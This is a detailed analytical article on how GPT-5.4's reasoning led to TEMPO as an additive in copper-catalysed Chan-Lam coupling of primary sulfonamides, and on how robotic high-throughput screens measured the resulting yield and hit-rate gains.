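4. TEMPO takes a hydrogen atom from the carbon next to the oxygen. The aldehyde leaves, the copper returns to Cu(I), and TEMPO becomes TEMPO-H.

The alcohol loses two electrons in step 4, one to copper and one, together with the hydrogen, to TEMPO. Oxygen then restores both.

Only part of this cycle could carry over to a Chan-Lam coupling. A sulfonamide does not undergo the hydrogen transfer in step 4, which is TEMPO's main role in the Stahl oxidation. Oxygen reoxidizes Cu(I) in that reaction, so if TEMPO takes electrons directly from Cu(I) in the Chan-Lam coupling, its role is different. The alcohol oxidation shows that copper and TEMPO work well together in air, but not that TEMPO will help form a carbon-nitrogen bond.

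### How GPT-5.4 came to primary sulfonamides

OpenAI's record of GPT-5.4's reasoning is a rewritten summary, 9,574 words long by Jastrzębski's count. It has three phases, with human chemists giving new instructions between them. GPT-5.4 responded to prompts about whether a general strategy could improve a given class of reactions, and ranked the resulting proposals by criteria such as tractability and novelty.

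The first phase began with solvents because the goal was a process suited to manufacturing, with little copper, no added ligand, air as the oxidant, and a solvent that was water-based or did not evaporate easily. GPT-5.4 considered deep eutectic solvents, mixtures that melt at a much lower temperature than their components. One published method used a deep eutectic solvent made from choline acetate and urea, but it still needed 20 mol% copper, a strong base and careful drying.

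The model then turned to boric acid, the by-product that forms when the aryl group moves from boron to copper. A computational study had suggested that boric acid stabilizes copper intermediates and makes Cu(I) easier to reoxidize. GPT-5.4 planned to test the idea with 50 boronic acids and 10 ordinary amines. It left out sulfonamides at this stage because it thought their products would probably be hard to identify.

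It reversed that decision after finding that others had already developed base-free couplings of ordinary amines, which left little to discover. Gandhi's group had shown that there were few examples with primary sulfonamides and that these were unpredictable. The products with one and two aryl groups also have different masses, so the screen could measure diarylation with a mass spectrometer.

The plan at the end of the first phase had no added oxidant. It combined boric acid with caesium or potassium fluoride, mostly at 1 mol% copper and in air, to see whether the two additives together would help the aryl group reach copper and keep the copper active.

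### Competing ideas in the second phase

At the chemists' suggestion, the second phase kept the 50 boronic acids and 10 sulfonamides and varied only the conditions. The record contains nine plans from the second phase and three from the third, and TEMPO appears in only five of the twelve.

| Phase | What the plan would test | Place of TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Six ligands, with two added oxidants | in one of ten conditions |
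| 2 | Copper salts with and without acetate | none |
| 2 | Ligands, with a peroxide in two conditions | none |
| 2 | Seven different oxidants | in one of ten conditions |
| 2 | Diols that bind the boronic acid | none |
| 2 | Ligands that bind copper at two or three points | none |
| 2 | Bases with different positive and negative ions | none |
| 2 | Four ligands, each with and without TEMPO | in four of ten conditions |
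| 2 | Six oxidants at low copper loading | none |
| 3 | First revision of that oxidant screen | none |
| 3 | Second revision | in one of ten conditions, at 20 mol% |
| 3 | Last plan | in one of ten conditions, at 20 mol% |

The ligand plans came from Han's group's work on sulfenamides, in which a ligand that bound copper at three points changed which product formed. GPT-5.4 reasoned that primary sulfonamides might also bind copper in an unproductive way. If so, a similar ligand should help most with compounds with many groups that can bind copper. If strong ligands instead slowed every reaction, they were probably blocking the copper.

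Another plan was to study the negative ions that accompany copper by comparing other copper salts with and without potassium acetate. An older study had proposed that acetate holds two copper atoms and the boron compound together before the aryl group moves from boron to copper. If acetate restored the activity of a poor salt, that would support the proposal. For the bases, the model would compare potassium and caesium versions of the same carbonate or fluoride. Adding a crown ether, a ring-shaped molecule that surrounds a metal ion, would show whether the effect came from the metal ion itself or from how freely the negative ion could move in solution.

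The diols were meant to limit side reactions. A diol has two O-H groups and can bind a boronic acid reversibly, so it might release the boronic acid slowly and leave less of it free to add a second aryl group. But pinacol, one of the diols in the plan, can deactivate copper. GPT-5.4 noted both possibilities, and that the bound form might react faster than the free acid.

Oxidants came up repeatedly because they could help interpret the other experiments. Han's coupling had given much less product in air than under oxygen, which suggested that reoxidation could limit the coupling of weak nitrogen partners. A higher yield with an added oxidant would suggest that reoxidation was the problem. If phenol also increased, that would mean the oxidant was destroying boronic acid as well.

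### Why TEMPO was in the plans

TEMPO appears in the record as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". A probe can be useful whether it raises or lowers the yield. TEMPO might speed up the coupling by carrying electrons away from Cu(I). It also traps carbon radicals, so it should slow the coupling if the reaction depends on them.

GPT-5.4 planned to distinguish between these explanations by also testing p-benzoquinone, another mild oxidant. If both compounds helped, that would suggest that copper reoxidation was too slow. If benzoquinone helped but TEMPO hurt, that would suggest that TEMPO was intercepting radicals. One plan also included looking for products in which an aryl group had attached to TEMPO. This is a reasonable way to narrow the possibilities, but TEMPO can also bind copper, and according to the record, no single by-product would settle the mechanism.

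While comparing ligands, GPT-5.4 judged the precedent for TEMPO in an ordinary heated Chan-Lam reaction to be weak, but later it cited an older Chan-Lam coupling with copper(II) acetate and TEMPO as evidence that the combination was feasible. The description fits Lam's 2001 system, so the model had probably come across that work before it wrote the final proposal. In Jastrzębski's somewhat different account, the model connected TEMPO's use in related oxidation chemistry with its role as a radical probe. Both the earlier coupling and this connection may have contributed to the proposal.

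The last plan of the second phase then left TEMPO out because, according to the record, a broad test of radical mediators would overlap with the work on ligands. GPT-5.4 narrowed the question to whether air can reoxidize copper fast enough at a loading of 1 mol% or less. It chose N-methylmorpholine N-oxide (NMO) and benzoquinone as the mild oxidants, and compared them with Selectfluor, hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and ammonium persulfate.

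NMO and benzoquinone were therefore the model's leading candidates. It predicted that they would make some of the substrate pairs that failed in air react, with fewer by-products than the harsher oxidants. A promising oxidant had to maintain a ratio of about 10:1 between singly arylated and diarylated product. In laboratory tests, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone lowered the yield.

### TEMPO returns in the third phase

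The chemists suggested keeping the plan's structure and refining small details. The first revision kept the same six oxidants, which did not include TEMPO. GPT-5.4 then decided that hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and persulfate were too similar to justify three places in the screen. It kept persulfate but removed hydrogen peroxide, which could release gas and oxidize the solvent, and Oxone, which would add a large amount of salt. It replaced them with TEMPO and tert-butyl hydroperoxide.

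Walker's group had shown that a mediator could outperform air, which supported this choice. The model still described TEMPO as deliberately ambiguous, and described either an increase or a decrease in yield as informative. TEMPO entered the final proposal during what the chemists had presented as a round of small adjustments, and nothing in the record indicates that a person suggested it.

One late addition to the plan was a control with 2 mol% copper and no oxidant other than air. If 1 mol% copper with an added oxidant did better than this control, the oxidant was probably doing more than making up for too little catalyst. The plan also included sulfite or thiosulfate to destroy leftover oxidant at the end of each reaction, so that the products would not keep changing before analysis.

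### From the last plan to the first screen

The first screen still compared oxidants and had a budget of about 5,000 reactions, but little else stayed the same. The supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues lists every set of conditions Maria ran.

| | Last recorded plan | First screen as run |
|---|---|---|
| Boronic acids × sulfonamides | 50 × 10, or 500 pairs | 8 × 12, or 96 pairs |
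| Sets of conditions | 10 | 53 |
| Total reactions | 5,000 | 5,088 |
| Copper(II) acetate | mostly 1 mol%, with controls at 2 and 20 mol% | 10, 20 or 40 mol% |
| TEMPO | 20 mol% | 100 mol% |
| Base | caesium fluoride, with 2,6-lutidine in one control | caesium fluoride, 2,6-lutidine or potassium carbonate |
| Solvent | DMSO and water | DMA, usually with dioxane or diglyme, and sometimes water |
| Boronic acid | 1.5 eq. | 1.29 eq. |
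| Temperature | 55 °C | 60 °C, with one set at 80 °C |

The solvent was changed because the chemists worried about combining dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) with strong oxidants. GPT-5.4 had noticed part of this problem when it removed hydrogen peroxide, but it had kept DMSO. The screen included hydrogen peroxide and Oxone again. Some of the mixtures still contained water because several of the oxidants are salts that do not dissolve in the organic solvents alone.

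A benefit at the larger amount of TEMPO, 100 mol%, does not show whether TEMPO is a mediator that oxygen repeatedly regenerates or a reagent that the reaction uses up. Each molecule of product leaves two Cu(I) atoms to reoxidize. If each TEMPO molecule takes one electron and air does not regenerate it, 20 mol% TEMPO could support a yield of only about 10%, so it would have to act as a mediator to do better. At 100 mol%, TEMPO could support a yield of about 50% without being regenerated.

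Neither screen answered GPT-5.4's question of whether air became inadequate at 1 mol% copper or less, because the lowest loading was 10 mol% in the first screen and 2.5 mol% in the second. The conditions tested were closer to those that had already worked for Gandhi's group, whose results Rzymkowski and colleagues used to choose their starting point. Testing fewer substrates also left room to vary the base, solvent and copper for each oxidant, which made it less likely that a useful oxidant would fail because of one poor choice of conditions.

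OpenAI writes that Maria generated the experimental grids from the proposal with "slight corrections by humans". The only correction it names is the removal of DMSO, so it is unclear whether the chemists or Maria AI raised the amounts of copper and TEMPO. Rzymkowski's group explain the choice of a full equivalent by saying that they expected mild organic oxidants such as TEMPO to pose little risk to the starting materials. They used most of the stronger oxidants at half that amount. The record of GPT-5.4's reasoning ends with the plan for 20 mol%, so it contains no such argument.

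### What the rewritten record can show

The record is useful evidence about the order in which ideas appeared and where the chemists intervened. Parts of it can also be checked. For example, its figures for Gandhi's study match the published ones, and its plans give volumes and concentrations in enough detail for a chemist to recalculate them.

The text is weaker evidence about why GPT-5.4 made a particular choice. It is an abridged rewrite, so its wording may not be the model's, and a reader cannot tell which arguments or alternatives are missing. It also follows a single line of proposals, although the system generated thousands. Other lines may have given TEMPO a larger role or never mentioned it.

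OpenAI released the record after the experiments had succeeded, so hindsight could have influenced what stayed in. A flattering edit is less likely, though, because the record describes TEMPO, the winning additive, as uncertain and then drops it from the plan. Jastrzębski also says that the system initially expressed doubt that TEMPO would help, and he describes some of its chemical reasoning as unclear or simplistic. He thinks the model would probably have given TEMPO a lower priority if the laboratory could not have run as many experiments.

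## The first screening round, which compared ten oxidants

In the first round, Maria ran all 96 pairings of 12 primary sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids under 53 sets of conditions, a total of 5,088 reactions. Rzymkowski and colleagues chose the kinds of compounds that medicinal chemists often use. The sulfonamides carried benzene rings, heteroaromatic rings or aliphatic (non-aromatic) groups. The boronic acids ranged from phenylboronic acid to pyridines with a fluorine, a chlorine or a trifluoromethyl group.

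The 96 pairs filled one 96-well plate for each set of conditions, so every oxidant was tested on the same mix of easy and difficult substrates. That left room for only one reaction per pair under each set of conditions, whereas Gandhi's group had collected their data in triplicate. Averaging over 96 pairs largely cancels out random errors in single wells, but not an error that affects a whole plate, such as a stock solution made up at the wrong strength.

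At 5,088 reactions, the round was not unusually large for this laboratory. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) gives a pace of 12,000 reactions a week, at which the round would take about three days.

The base, solvent and copper also varied across the 53 sets of conditions. The base was caesium fluoride in 20 sets, potassium carbonate in 17 and 2,6-lutidine, an organic base, in 16. The copper loading was 10 mol% in 33 sets, 20 mol% in 6 and 40 mol% in 14.

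The screen did not use 1,2-dichloroethane, the solvent that had worked best for Gandhi's group. In OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning, one drawback of the earlier conditions was their reliance on a chlorinated or volatile solvent. Diglyme, one of the screen's two main solvents, boils at about 162 °C, so little of it should evaporate from a tiny well at 60 °C.

### From an empty well to a chromatogram

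To prepare a well with the best TEMPO conditions of this round, an Opentrons pipetting robot added 2 µL of a sulfonamide solution (0.4 µmol) and 2.58 µL of a boronic acid solution (0.516 µmol). It then added solvent, 0.04 µmol of copper(II) acetate and 0.4 µmol of TEMPO. The total volume was 28.58 µL, so the sulfonamide concentration was 14 mM. Every well contained some DMA because the sulfonamide, boronic acid and copper were dissolved in it. In this well, the liquid was 30% DMA and 70% diglyme.

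Rzymkowski's group had to keep the mixture dilute so that the ingredients would stay dissolved. They made the later hand-run reactions three times as concentrated. Dilution usually slows a coupling because the partners meet less often. This may be one reason why measured yields tend to be lower at the microlitre scale than in larger reactions, as Molecule.one's Piotr Byrski told Buntz.

The base was harder to dispense because each well needed only about 0.11 mg of potassium carbonate, too little to weigh out thousands of times. The laboratory used ChemBeads, small beads coated with the solid, which are heavy enough for a machine to measure. The chemists dispensed the inorganic bases in a glovebox filled with argon because they absorb moisture. They then sealed the plates with aluminium foil in ordinary air before heating and shaking them.

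The reactions without an added oxidant depended on oxygen from the air, so any argon left in the wells would have lowered their yields. Without reoxidation, 10 mol% copper can give a yield of at most 5%, but the control at that loading averaged 12.2%, so oxygen did reach the mixture. Each well also had at least 190 µL of free space, which would hold about 1.6 µmol of oxygen if filled with air, four times the amount of sulfonamide. Rzymkowski and colleagues do not report how much air actually replaced the argon.

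After the plates had cooled, the laboratory added 190 µL of acetonitrile containing 0.1 µmol of caffeine, the standard for the yield calculation. It then added EDTA, which binds copper tightly and so stops the coupling. It stirred the mixtures for 90 minutes, then filtered them in a centrifuge to remove solids.

GPT-5.4's last plan included sulfite or thiosulfate to destroy leftover oxidant, but the published procedure has no such step. EDTA does not remove peroxides, so a strong oxidant could have kept oxidizing unused boronic acid while the samples waited for analysis. This would mainly affect the measured amount of phenol, since the coupled product is harder to oxidize.

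Each analysis took three minutes, so 5,088 samples would take more than ten days on one instrument. The detector measured light absorption at wavelengths from 210 to 500 nm, and a mass spectrometer identified which peak had the mass of the expected product.

A short run may let two compounds leave the column together and give a single peak. To check for this, the laboratory reanalysed some second-round samples, from the optimized TEMPO conditions and the matching controls, with a method that took almost twice as long. Rzymkowski's group found no significant difference in the conclusions.

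### How a peak becomes a yield

The calculation relies on the Beer–Lambert law, under which the light a dissolved compound absorbs is proportional to its concentration. The area of a peak, A, therefore depends on the amount of the compound and on its molar absorption coefficient, ε, a measure of how strongly it absorbs. Each well contained one caffeine molecule for every four molecules of sulfonamide at the start, so in its simplest form the calculation is:

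yield = 0.25 × (A of product ÷ A of caffeine) × (ε of caffeine ÷ ε of product)

If the product's peak is twice as large as caffeine's, the yield is 50% when the two compounds absorb equally strongly, but 25% when the product absorbs twice as strongly as caffeine.

Chemists normally calibrate the signal with a pure sample of the product, as Gandhi's group did for 64 products. Molecule.one instead predicts the product's absorption with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for calculating how electrons behave in a molecule. Unlike the simple formula, its calculation uses caffeine's peak at a single wavelength, 254 nm, but adds up the product's absorption over the detector's whole range. Adding up the absorption probably makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the predicted wavelengths.

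The caffeine corrects for errors that occur after it is added, such as a slightly small injection, but not for earlier errors, such as the robot dispensing too little sulfonamide at the start.

A published method of the same kind gives some idea of the accuracy possible. In *Calibration-free reaction yield quantification by HPLC*, McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on about 38,000 measurements to predict absorption coefficients. On 1,000 molecules the model had not seen, its average error was 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.6. A few very poor predictions accounted for much of this error, and typical yield estimates were within 20% of the measured value.

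McDonald and colleagues tested their estimates by comparing yields from real reactions with calibration curves made from pure products, and by analysing mixtures of known concentration. In the known mixtures, most of the error came from pipetting, especially with volumes under 2 µL. Molecule.one's robot is a different model, but the volumes of its starting materials were only slightly larger.

### What outsiders cannot check

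Molecule.one has published no comparable test. It trained its own models to identify peaks and estimate yields, and describes them as more accurate than commercial software, but gives no error rate. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that the company may share its confidential methods privately on request. Byrski told Buntz that there was no plan to release the raw data from the screens. The protocols and full lists of conditions are public, so another laboratory can repeat the reactions, but it cannot recalculate the original yields.

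An error in a product's predicted absorption cancels out in the ratio of its yields with and without TEMPO, but it can still affect the hit rate, the share of reactions with an estimated yield above 30%. Suppose a product's true yield is 10% without TEMPO and 16% with it. If the predicted absorption is half the true value, the estimates become 20% and 32%, and only the reaction with TEMPO counts as a hit. If the predicted absorption is too high, a real gain could be missing from the hit rate.

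Overlapping peaks could bias the comparison. TEMPO absorbs ultraviolet light. If TEMPO or something formed from it left the column together with a product, the product's peak would look larger only in the wells with TEMPO. Mass spectrometry and the longer reanalysis make a widespread error of this kind less likely, but outsiders would need the chromatograms to rule it out.

The published results of the first round cover only 17 of the 53 sets of conditions, and they give averages over the 96 pairs rather than a yield for each pair. The averages don't show whether TEMPO made failed couplings work or mostly improved couplings that already worked.

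### The ten oxidants

Besides TEMPO, the screen included the two mild oxidants that GPT-5.4 had favoured, NMO and p-benzoquinone. Five others were peroxides or related compounds: tert-butyl peroxide, hydrogen peroxide, sodium percarbonate (a solid that releases hydrogen peroxide), Oxone and ammonium persulfate. The remaining two were Selectfluor, which chemists use mainly to add fluorine to molecules, and Dess–Martin periodinane (DMP), an iodine compound that oxidizes alcohols.

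Rzymkowski's group compared the oxidants at a copper loading of 10 mol%, using the conditions that had given the best results for each oxidant at that loading.

| Added oxidant | Amount | Sets of conditions in the whole screen | Base and solvents in the 10 mol% copper comparison | Mean estimated yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | caesium fluoride; DMA, dioxane | 12.2% |
| TEMPO | 1 eq. | 6 | potassium carbonate; DMA, diglyme | 19.6% |
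| NMO | 1 eq. | 5 | potassium carbonate; DMA, diglyme | similar to none |
| tert-Butyl peroxide | 0.5 eq. | 5 | potassium carbonate; DMA, diglyme | similar to none |
| p-Benzoquinone | 1 eq. | 5 | potassium carbonate; DMA, diglyme | much lower |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 0.5 eq. | 4 | potassium carbonate; DMA, diglyme | much lower |
| DMP | 1 eq. | 4 | caesium fluoride; DMA, diglyme | much lower |
| Selectfluor | 0.5 or 1 eq. | 5 | potassium carbonate; DMA, dioxane, water | much lower |
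| Oxone | 0.5 eq. | 4 | potassium carbonate; DMA, dioxane, water | much lower |
| Sodium percarbonate | 0.5 eq. | 4 | caesium fluoride; DMA, dioxane, water | much lower |
| Ammonium persulfate | 0.5 eq. | 5 | 2,6-lutidine; DMA, dioxane, water | much lower |

TEMPO was the only oxidant that clearly helped, raising the mean yield by 7.4 percentage points and the hit rate from 9.9% to 26.6%. Seven of the other nine lowered the yield substantially, and the stronger oxidants often increased phenol formation.

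Rzymkowski and colleagues put more weight on the hit rate than on the mean, because they wanted conditions that work for many substrates. The gain was useful, but nearly three-quarters of the pairs still gave an estimated yield of 30% or less with TEMPO, and those pairs averaged at most about 16%.

The hit rates also show why the missing data matter. They correspond to roughly 10 hits without an oxidant and 26 with TEMPO out of 96 pairs, but neither is an exact fraction of 96. Nine hits would be 9.4%, for example, and ten would be 10.4%. Both hit rates fit a total of 192, which could mean two measurements per pair, but they could also result from excluding some wells. Either way, random errors in single wells are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the rates.

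The screen was also meant to record diarylation, but the published comparison of oxidants covers only the wanted product and oxidative deboronation, so it does not show whether any oxidant met GPT-5.4's target of about ten singly arylated molecules for every diarylated one.

### Were the amounts comparable?

The different amounts of oxidant do not explain TEMPO's advantage. Each TEMPO molecule takes one electron, whereas a molecule of hydrogen peroxide, tert-butyl peroxide or persulfate can take two, so half an equivalent of these has the same oxidizing capacity as one equivalent of TEMPO. NMO and benzoquinone can also take two electrons per molecule, so at one equivalent they had twice TEMPO's capacity.

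The amount of Selectfluor is uncertain. The preprint's main text gives 0.5 eq., the same as for most of the other strong oxidants, but the supporting information gives 100 mol%, or 1 eq., for all five sets of conditions with Selectfluor. If the supporting information is right, Selectfluor was tested at twice the amount stated in the main text, and a smaller amount might have done less damage. DMP, another strong oxidant, was also used at 1 eq. Neither the uncertainty about Selectfluor nor the amount of DMP affects the comparison between TEMPO and the control.

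Water is a larger problem for four of the oxidants. Maria always ran Selectfluor, Oxone, percarbonate and persulfate with about 2 µL of water per well to help them dissolve, or roughly 275 molecules of water for each molecule of sulfonamide. The general recipe from Gandhi's group uses 10. Vantourout's group had shown that water can increase phenol formation and lower the yield. None of the six controls contained added water, so the screen cannot show how much of the harm came from these oxidants and how much came from the water.

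The evidence is better for NMO, benzoquinone, tert-butyl peroxide and hydrogen peroxide, which were tested in the same solvents as TEMPO (DMA and diglyme), with potassium carbonate and the same copper loading. Benzoquinone is especially informative because, like TEMPO, it is a mild organic oxidant and was present in the same amount, yet it lowered the yield, so mildness alone is evidently not enough for an oxidant to help this reaction.

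### Was the control fair?

The comparison between TEMPO and no oxidant is less direct because the base and solvent also changed. The control used caesium fluoride and dioxane, while the TEMPO reactions used potassium carbonate and diglyme. Part of the rise from 12.2% to 19.6% could come from a better base or solvent.

The NMO result is some evidence against this. NMO was tested with the same base and solvents as TEMPO, and its mean yield was about the same as the control's. If those conditions alone raised the yield much, NMO should have beaten the control too, unless NMO itself lowered the yield by about as much.

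Maria ran the exact control, with potassium carbonate, diglyme, 10 mol% copper and no added oxidant, but the published results do not show its yield separately. Rzymkowski and colleagues selected the best result at 10 mol% copper for each oxidant and for the control, and for the control they selected the caesium fluoride run. The exact control must therefore have done no better than that run on whatever measure they used. If that measure was the hit rate, the gain from TEMPO under identical conditions was at least as large as the published one.

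Choosing the best run favours oxidants with more attempts. At 10 mol% copper, TEMPO had four attempts, the control and most other oxidants had three, and DMP had two. One extra attempt is unlikely to explain TEMPO's lead over oxidants that sharply reduced the yield. But the best of several runs probably benefited from some luck, so 19.6% may be slightly too high.

A second comparison in the supporting information removes the limit on copper and shows each oxidant under its best conditions from the whole screen. The best control used the same base and solvents as the TEMPO reactions, but 40 mol% copper instead of 10 mol%. TEMPO still outperformed this control, although 40 mol% copper could give a 20% yield without any reoxidation, compared with 5% for 10 mol%.

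This result also helps with the missing control. Of the six runs without an added oxidant, the one with 40 mol% copper was the best, and the exact control was one of the other five. If TEMPO did better than the best run, it also did better than the exact control, so the change of base and solvent cannot explain the whole improvement. The comparison does not measure how much of the gain came from TEMPO, because the copper loading also differs. To measure this, the second round included reactions with and without TEMPO in the same base and solvents at several copper loadings.

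## The second screening round and the reported gains in yield and scope

GPT-5.4 proposed a second round centred on TEMPO, in which Maria ran 96 substrate pairs under 52 sets of conditions, a total of 4,992 reactions.

The laboratory had run out of one boronic acid and two sulfonamides, so Rzymkowski and colleagues replaced them for the second round. The remaining seven boronic acids and ten sulfonamides make up 70 of the 96 pairs, so the other 26 pairs were new. Averages from the two rounds are therefore not strictly comparable, even under identical conditions.

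### What the round varied

In 22 of the 52 sets, only the amounts of copper(II) acetate and TEMPO changed. Twenty of these cover every combination of four copper loadings (2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mol%) and five amounts of TEMPO (none, 5, 25, 100 and 200 mol%). Most of the other sets started from the best TEMPO conditions of the first round (10 mol% copper and 1 eq. of TEMPO) and changed one ingredient or setting. The full list is in the supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues.

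| What changed | Sets | What Maria tested |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and TEMPO | 22 | the grid, plus 50 mol% TEMPO at 10 mol% copper, and 40 mol% copper without TEMPO |
| Base | 10 | 1 or 4 eq. of potassium carbonate; 2 or 4 eq. of potassium phosphate; 4 eq. of caesium fluoride (listed twice); sodium carbonate, caesium carbonate, potassium bicarbonate and potassium acetate |
| Solvent | 6 | DMA alone; DMA with dioxane or n-butanol; three mixtures with 10% or 20% water |
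| Additive | 6 | three compounds related to TEMPO; TEMPO with NMO or benzoquinone; NMO alone |
| Copper source | 3 | copper(II) triflate, copper(II) chloride and Cu(MeCN)4PF6 |
| Amount of boronic acid | 2 | 1 or 2 eq. |
| Base and solvent together | 2 | potassium tert-butoxide in DMA, n-butanol and water, with and without TEMPO |
| Temperature | 1 | 80 °C |

A single effect is easier to measure with this design than with the first round's, because any two neighbouring sets in the grid differ only in copper or only in TEMPO.

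The two caesium fluoride entries are identical, and one may be a misprint for 2 eq. If it is a true repeat, the two results would show how much a 96-pair average varies from plate to plate, which would help in judging every other comparison in the screen. The preprint does not discuss either result.

### The recipe and the headline figures

The best overall results came from 2 eq. of TEMPO, 20 mol% copper(II) acetate, 1.29 eq. of boronic acid and 2 eq. of potassium carbonate in DMA and diglyme (3:7 by volume) at 60 °C for 18 hours.

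The recipe has twice as much copper and twice as much TEMPO as the best conditions of the first round, but is otherwise the same. Both amounts are the highest in the grid, so the optimum may lie outside it. Maria did not try more than 2 eq. of TEMPO, or combine TEMPO with 40 mol% copper, in this round.

This recipe gave a mean estimated yield of 25.2%, compared with 16.6% for the control without an added oxidant, a relative increase of about 50%. The hit rate rose from 15.6% (15 of the 96 pairs) to 37.5% (36 pairs).

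TEMPO could have produced the larger change in the hit rate without helping the better couplings more than the rest. If it raised every yield by half, each pair that gave between 20% and 30% without TEMPO would become a hit. Many yields were evidently not far below the 30% threshold, so a moderate improvement raised many of them above it. The other 60 pairs still gave 30% or less, and averaged at most about 22%.

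OpenAI also reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12). These figures are based on each compound's average yield, so a boronic acid counts as improved if its mean yield over the 12 sulfonamides went up, even if some of those couplings got worse. Both percentages come from the same 96 pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

It would be more useful to know how many of the 96 couplings improved. The supporting information charts a yield for every pair, but it compares TEMPO with 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, not with the control.

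OpenAI and Rzymkowski and colleagues differ slightly on how many sulfonamides improved. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that TEMPO improved the mean yield for most substrates, and name one boronic acid (B01) and one sulfonamide (S04) as slightly worse. One exception among eight boronic acids matches OpenAI's figure of 88% improved. One exception among twelve sulfonamides would leave 92% improved, but OpenAI reports 83%, so it must have counted a second sulfonamide as not improved. That sulfonamide's mean yield may have stayed about the same, in which case both descriptions could be correct.

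The preprint is also inconsistent about what these averages cover. The main text calls them averages across all conditions, while the caption describes a comparison between the optimized conditions and the control. OpenAI's wording matches the caption.

### How yield changed with TEMPO and copper

At 20 mol% copper, the mean yield rose from 16.7% without TEMPO to 25.3% with 2 equivalents. Both values are within 0.1 percentage points of the headline figures, so the headline control was almost certainly the TEMPO-free reaction with the same copper, base and solvents. The second round therefore provides the direct comparison missing from the first round's published results.

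Mean yield generally rose with the amount of TEMPO at most of the copper loadings. The best result needed 2 eq. of TEMPO, which is a practical drawback, since TEMPO would have been a minor ingredient, like the copper, if 5 mol% had been enough.

Raising the copper loading without TEMPO increased the yield, but much less than the optimized recipe did. This agrees with the first round, in which 10 mol% copper with TEMPO outperformed 40 mol% copper without it.

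At 20 mol% copper, each copper atom made an average of 0.8 product molecules without TEMPO and 1.3 with it. The first-round recipe had made about 2.0 per copper atom, at a mean yield of 19.6%. The 26 new pairs make this comparison inexact, but the extra copper in the optimized recipe seems to have given more product overall and less product per copper atom.

Rzymkowski and colleagues report that TEMPO still helped at copper loadings between 2.5 and 10 mol%, and suggest that this could be useful in manufacturing, where chemists try to limit the metal left in the product. Without reoxidation, 2.5 mol% copper could give a yield of at most 1.25%, so nearly all the product at that loading depends on an oxidant that reoxidizes the copper. But yields at these loadings were still low. The highest mean in the grid was 25.3%, at 20 mol% copper.

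### Two leads for later work

Two of the changes to the first-round recipe, replacing potassium carbonate with potassium phosphate and replacing diglyme with n-butanol, showed what Rzymkowski's group call an early benefit. The group kept the original base and solvents in the optimized recipe and left a fuller search for later.

Both leads have some support from earlier work, since Gandhi and colleagues had good results with potassium phosphate and with another alcohol, ethanol.

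Maria tested each change separately, at 10 mol% copper and 1 eq. of TEMPO. Nobody has reported results from combining phosphate with n-butanol, or from adding either to the optimized recipe, so the 25.2% mean yield is probably not the highest achievable with TEMPO on these substrates. It is also unclear how much of each benefit depends on TEMPO, because the round did not include matching reactions that used phosphate or n-butanol without the additive.

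### Which substrates did well

Three of the sulfonamides with the highest mean yields (S06, S10 and S12) have electron-withdrawing groups. Gandhi's group had seen the same pattern without TEMPO. S12 coupled well even though it also has a substituent next to the sulfonyl group, where crowding could have slowed the reaction. S05, a pyrazole with several substituents, averaged about 28%. Rzymkowski's group single it out as a sign that the method tolerates complex rings, although 28% is only a little above the average for the whole set.

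Among the boronic acids, a pyridine with an amide group (B03) performed best, and a similar pyridine with a trifluoromethyl group (B05) came third. Phenylboronic acid (B08) and its 4-methyl derivative (B04) also gave consistently good results. The chemists suggest that the aryl group moves easily from boron to copper in these two simple compounds, which have little crowding around the boron.

A reaction that gives a high yield with TEMPO may work almost as well without it. Rzymkowski's group report that the gains were largest for electron-poor boronic acids. Help here is useful because Vijayan and colleagues had described these boronic acids as poor partners in Chan-Lam coupling, and many of the heteroaromatic rings that medicinal chemists want to attach are electron-poor.

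Two boronic acids with amino groups remained poor substrates. B01 has a dimethylamino group two positions away from the boron-bearing carbon, and B07 has a morpholine ring directly opposite it. The chemists attribute the poor results to the nitrogen in these groups, which they think binds copper and takes it out of the reaction.

Copper binding is a plausible explanation, but it cannot be the only factor, because two of the three best boronic acids were pyridines, which also bind copper. Both carry electron-withdrawing groups that weaken the ring nitrogen's binding to copper, so the explanation may still be correct. A simple test would be to add dimethylaniline, which has the amino group but no boron, to a coupling that normally works. If the amine disables the copper, the yield should fall. The preprint does not report this experiment.

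The position of the amino group also matters. B02 has the same dimethylamino group as B01, but right next to the boron-bearing carbon, and its mean yield rose to 21% with TEMPO. Rzymkowski's group propose that a nitrogen in this position can hold the copper close to the carbon-boron bond, where it needs to be. If so, copper binding helps the reaction of B02 but hinders that of B01. With only one example of each effect, this hypothesis needs more experiments before chemists could use it to choose substrates.

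The preprint does not explain why S04 differed, and the difference may be due to experimental error. Each sulfonamide's average covers only eight reactions per set of conditions, so errors in one or two wells could turn a small gain into a small loss.

### Could the gain be partly luck?

Rzymkowski's group chose the best recipe from the second-round results and then used the same results to report how well it worked. This tends to exaggerate gains, because the best of many measurements is usually best partly because of favourable errors, which would not recur if somebody repeated the reactions.

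A rough calculation suggests that the exaggeration is small compared with the reported gain of 8.6 percentage points. If the random error in a single well is typically 10 points, the error in an average over 96 wells is about 1 point. If all 52 sets had the same true mean, the best of them would then look about 2 points better than it really was.

Averaging does not reduce an error that affects a whole plate. If the caffeine standard in one plate were 10% too weak, a true mean of 22.7% would appear as 25.2%. Two other features of the round protect better against such errors.

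The dose trend is the first evidence that the best result was not due to chance. Yield generally rose with added TEMPO at most copper loadings, and the winning recipe is at the end of that rise. Chance could produce this trend only if the errors on several separate plates happened to follow the order of the TEMPO doses.

Maria also repeated the best TEMPO recipe from the first round. The chemists had chosen it before they had any second-round data, so the selection problem did not affect its new result. The second round included a control with the same 10 mol% copper, base and solvents, and the group report that TEMPO still helped at that loading. The effect therefore appeared again in new reactions, about a quarter of which used new pairs of substrates.

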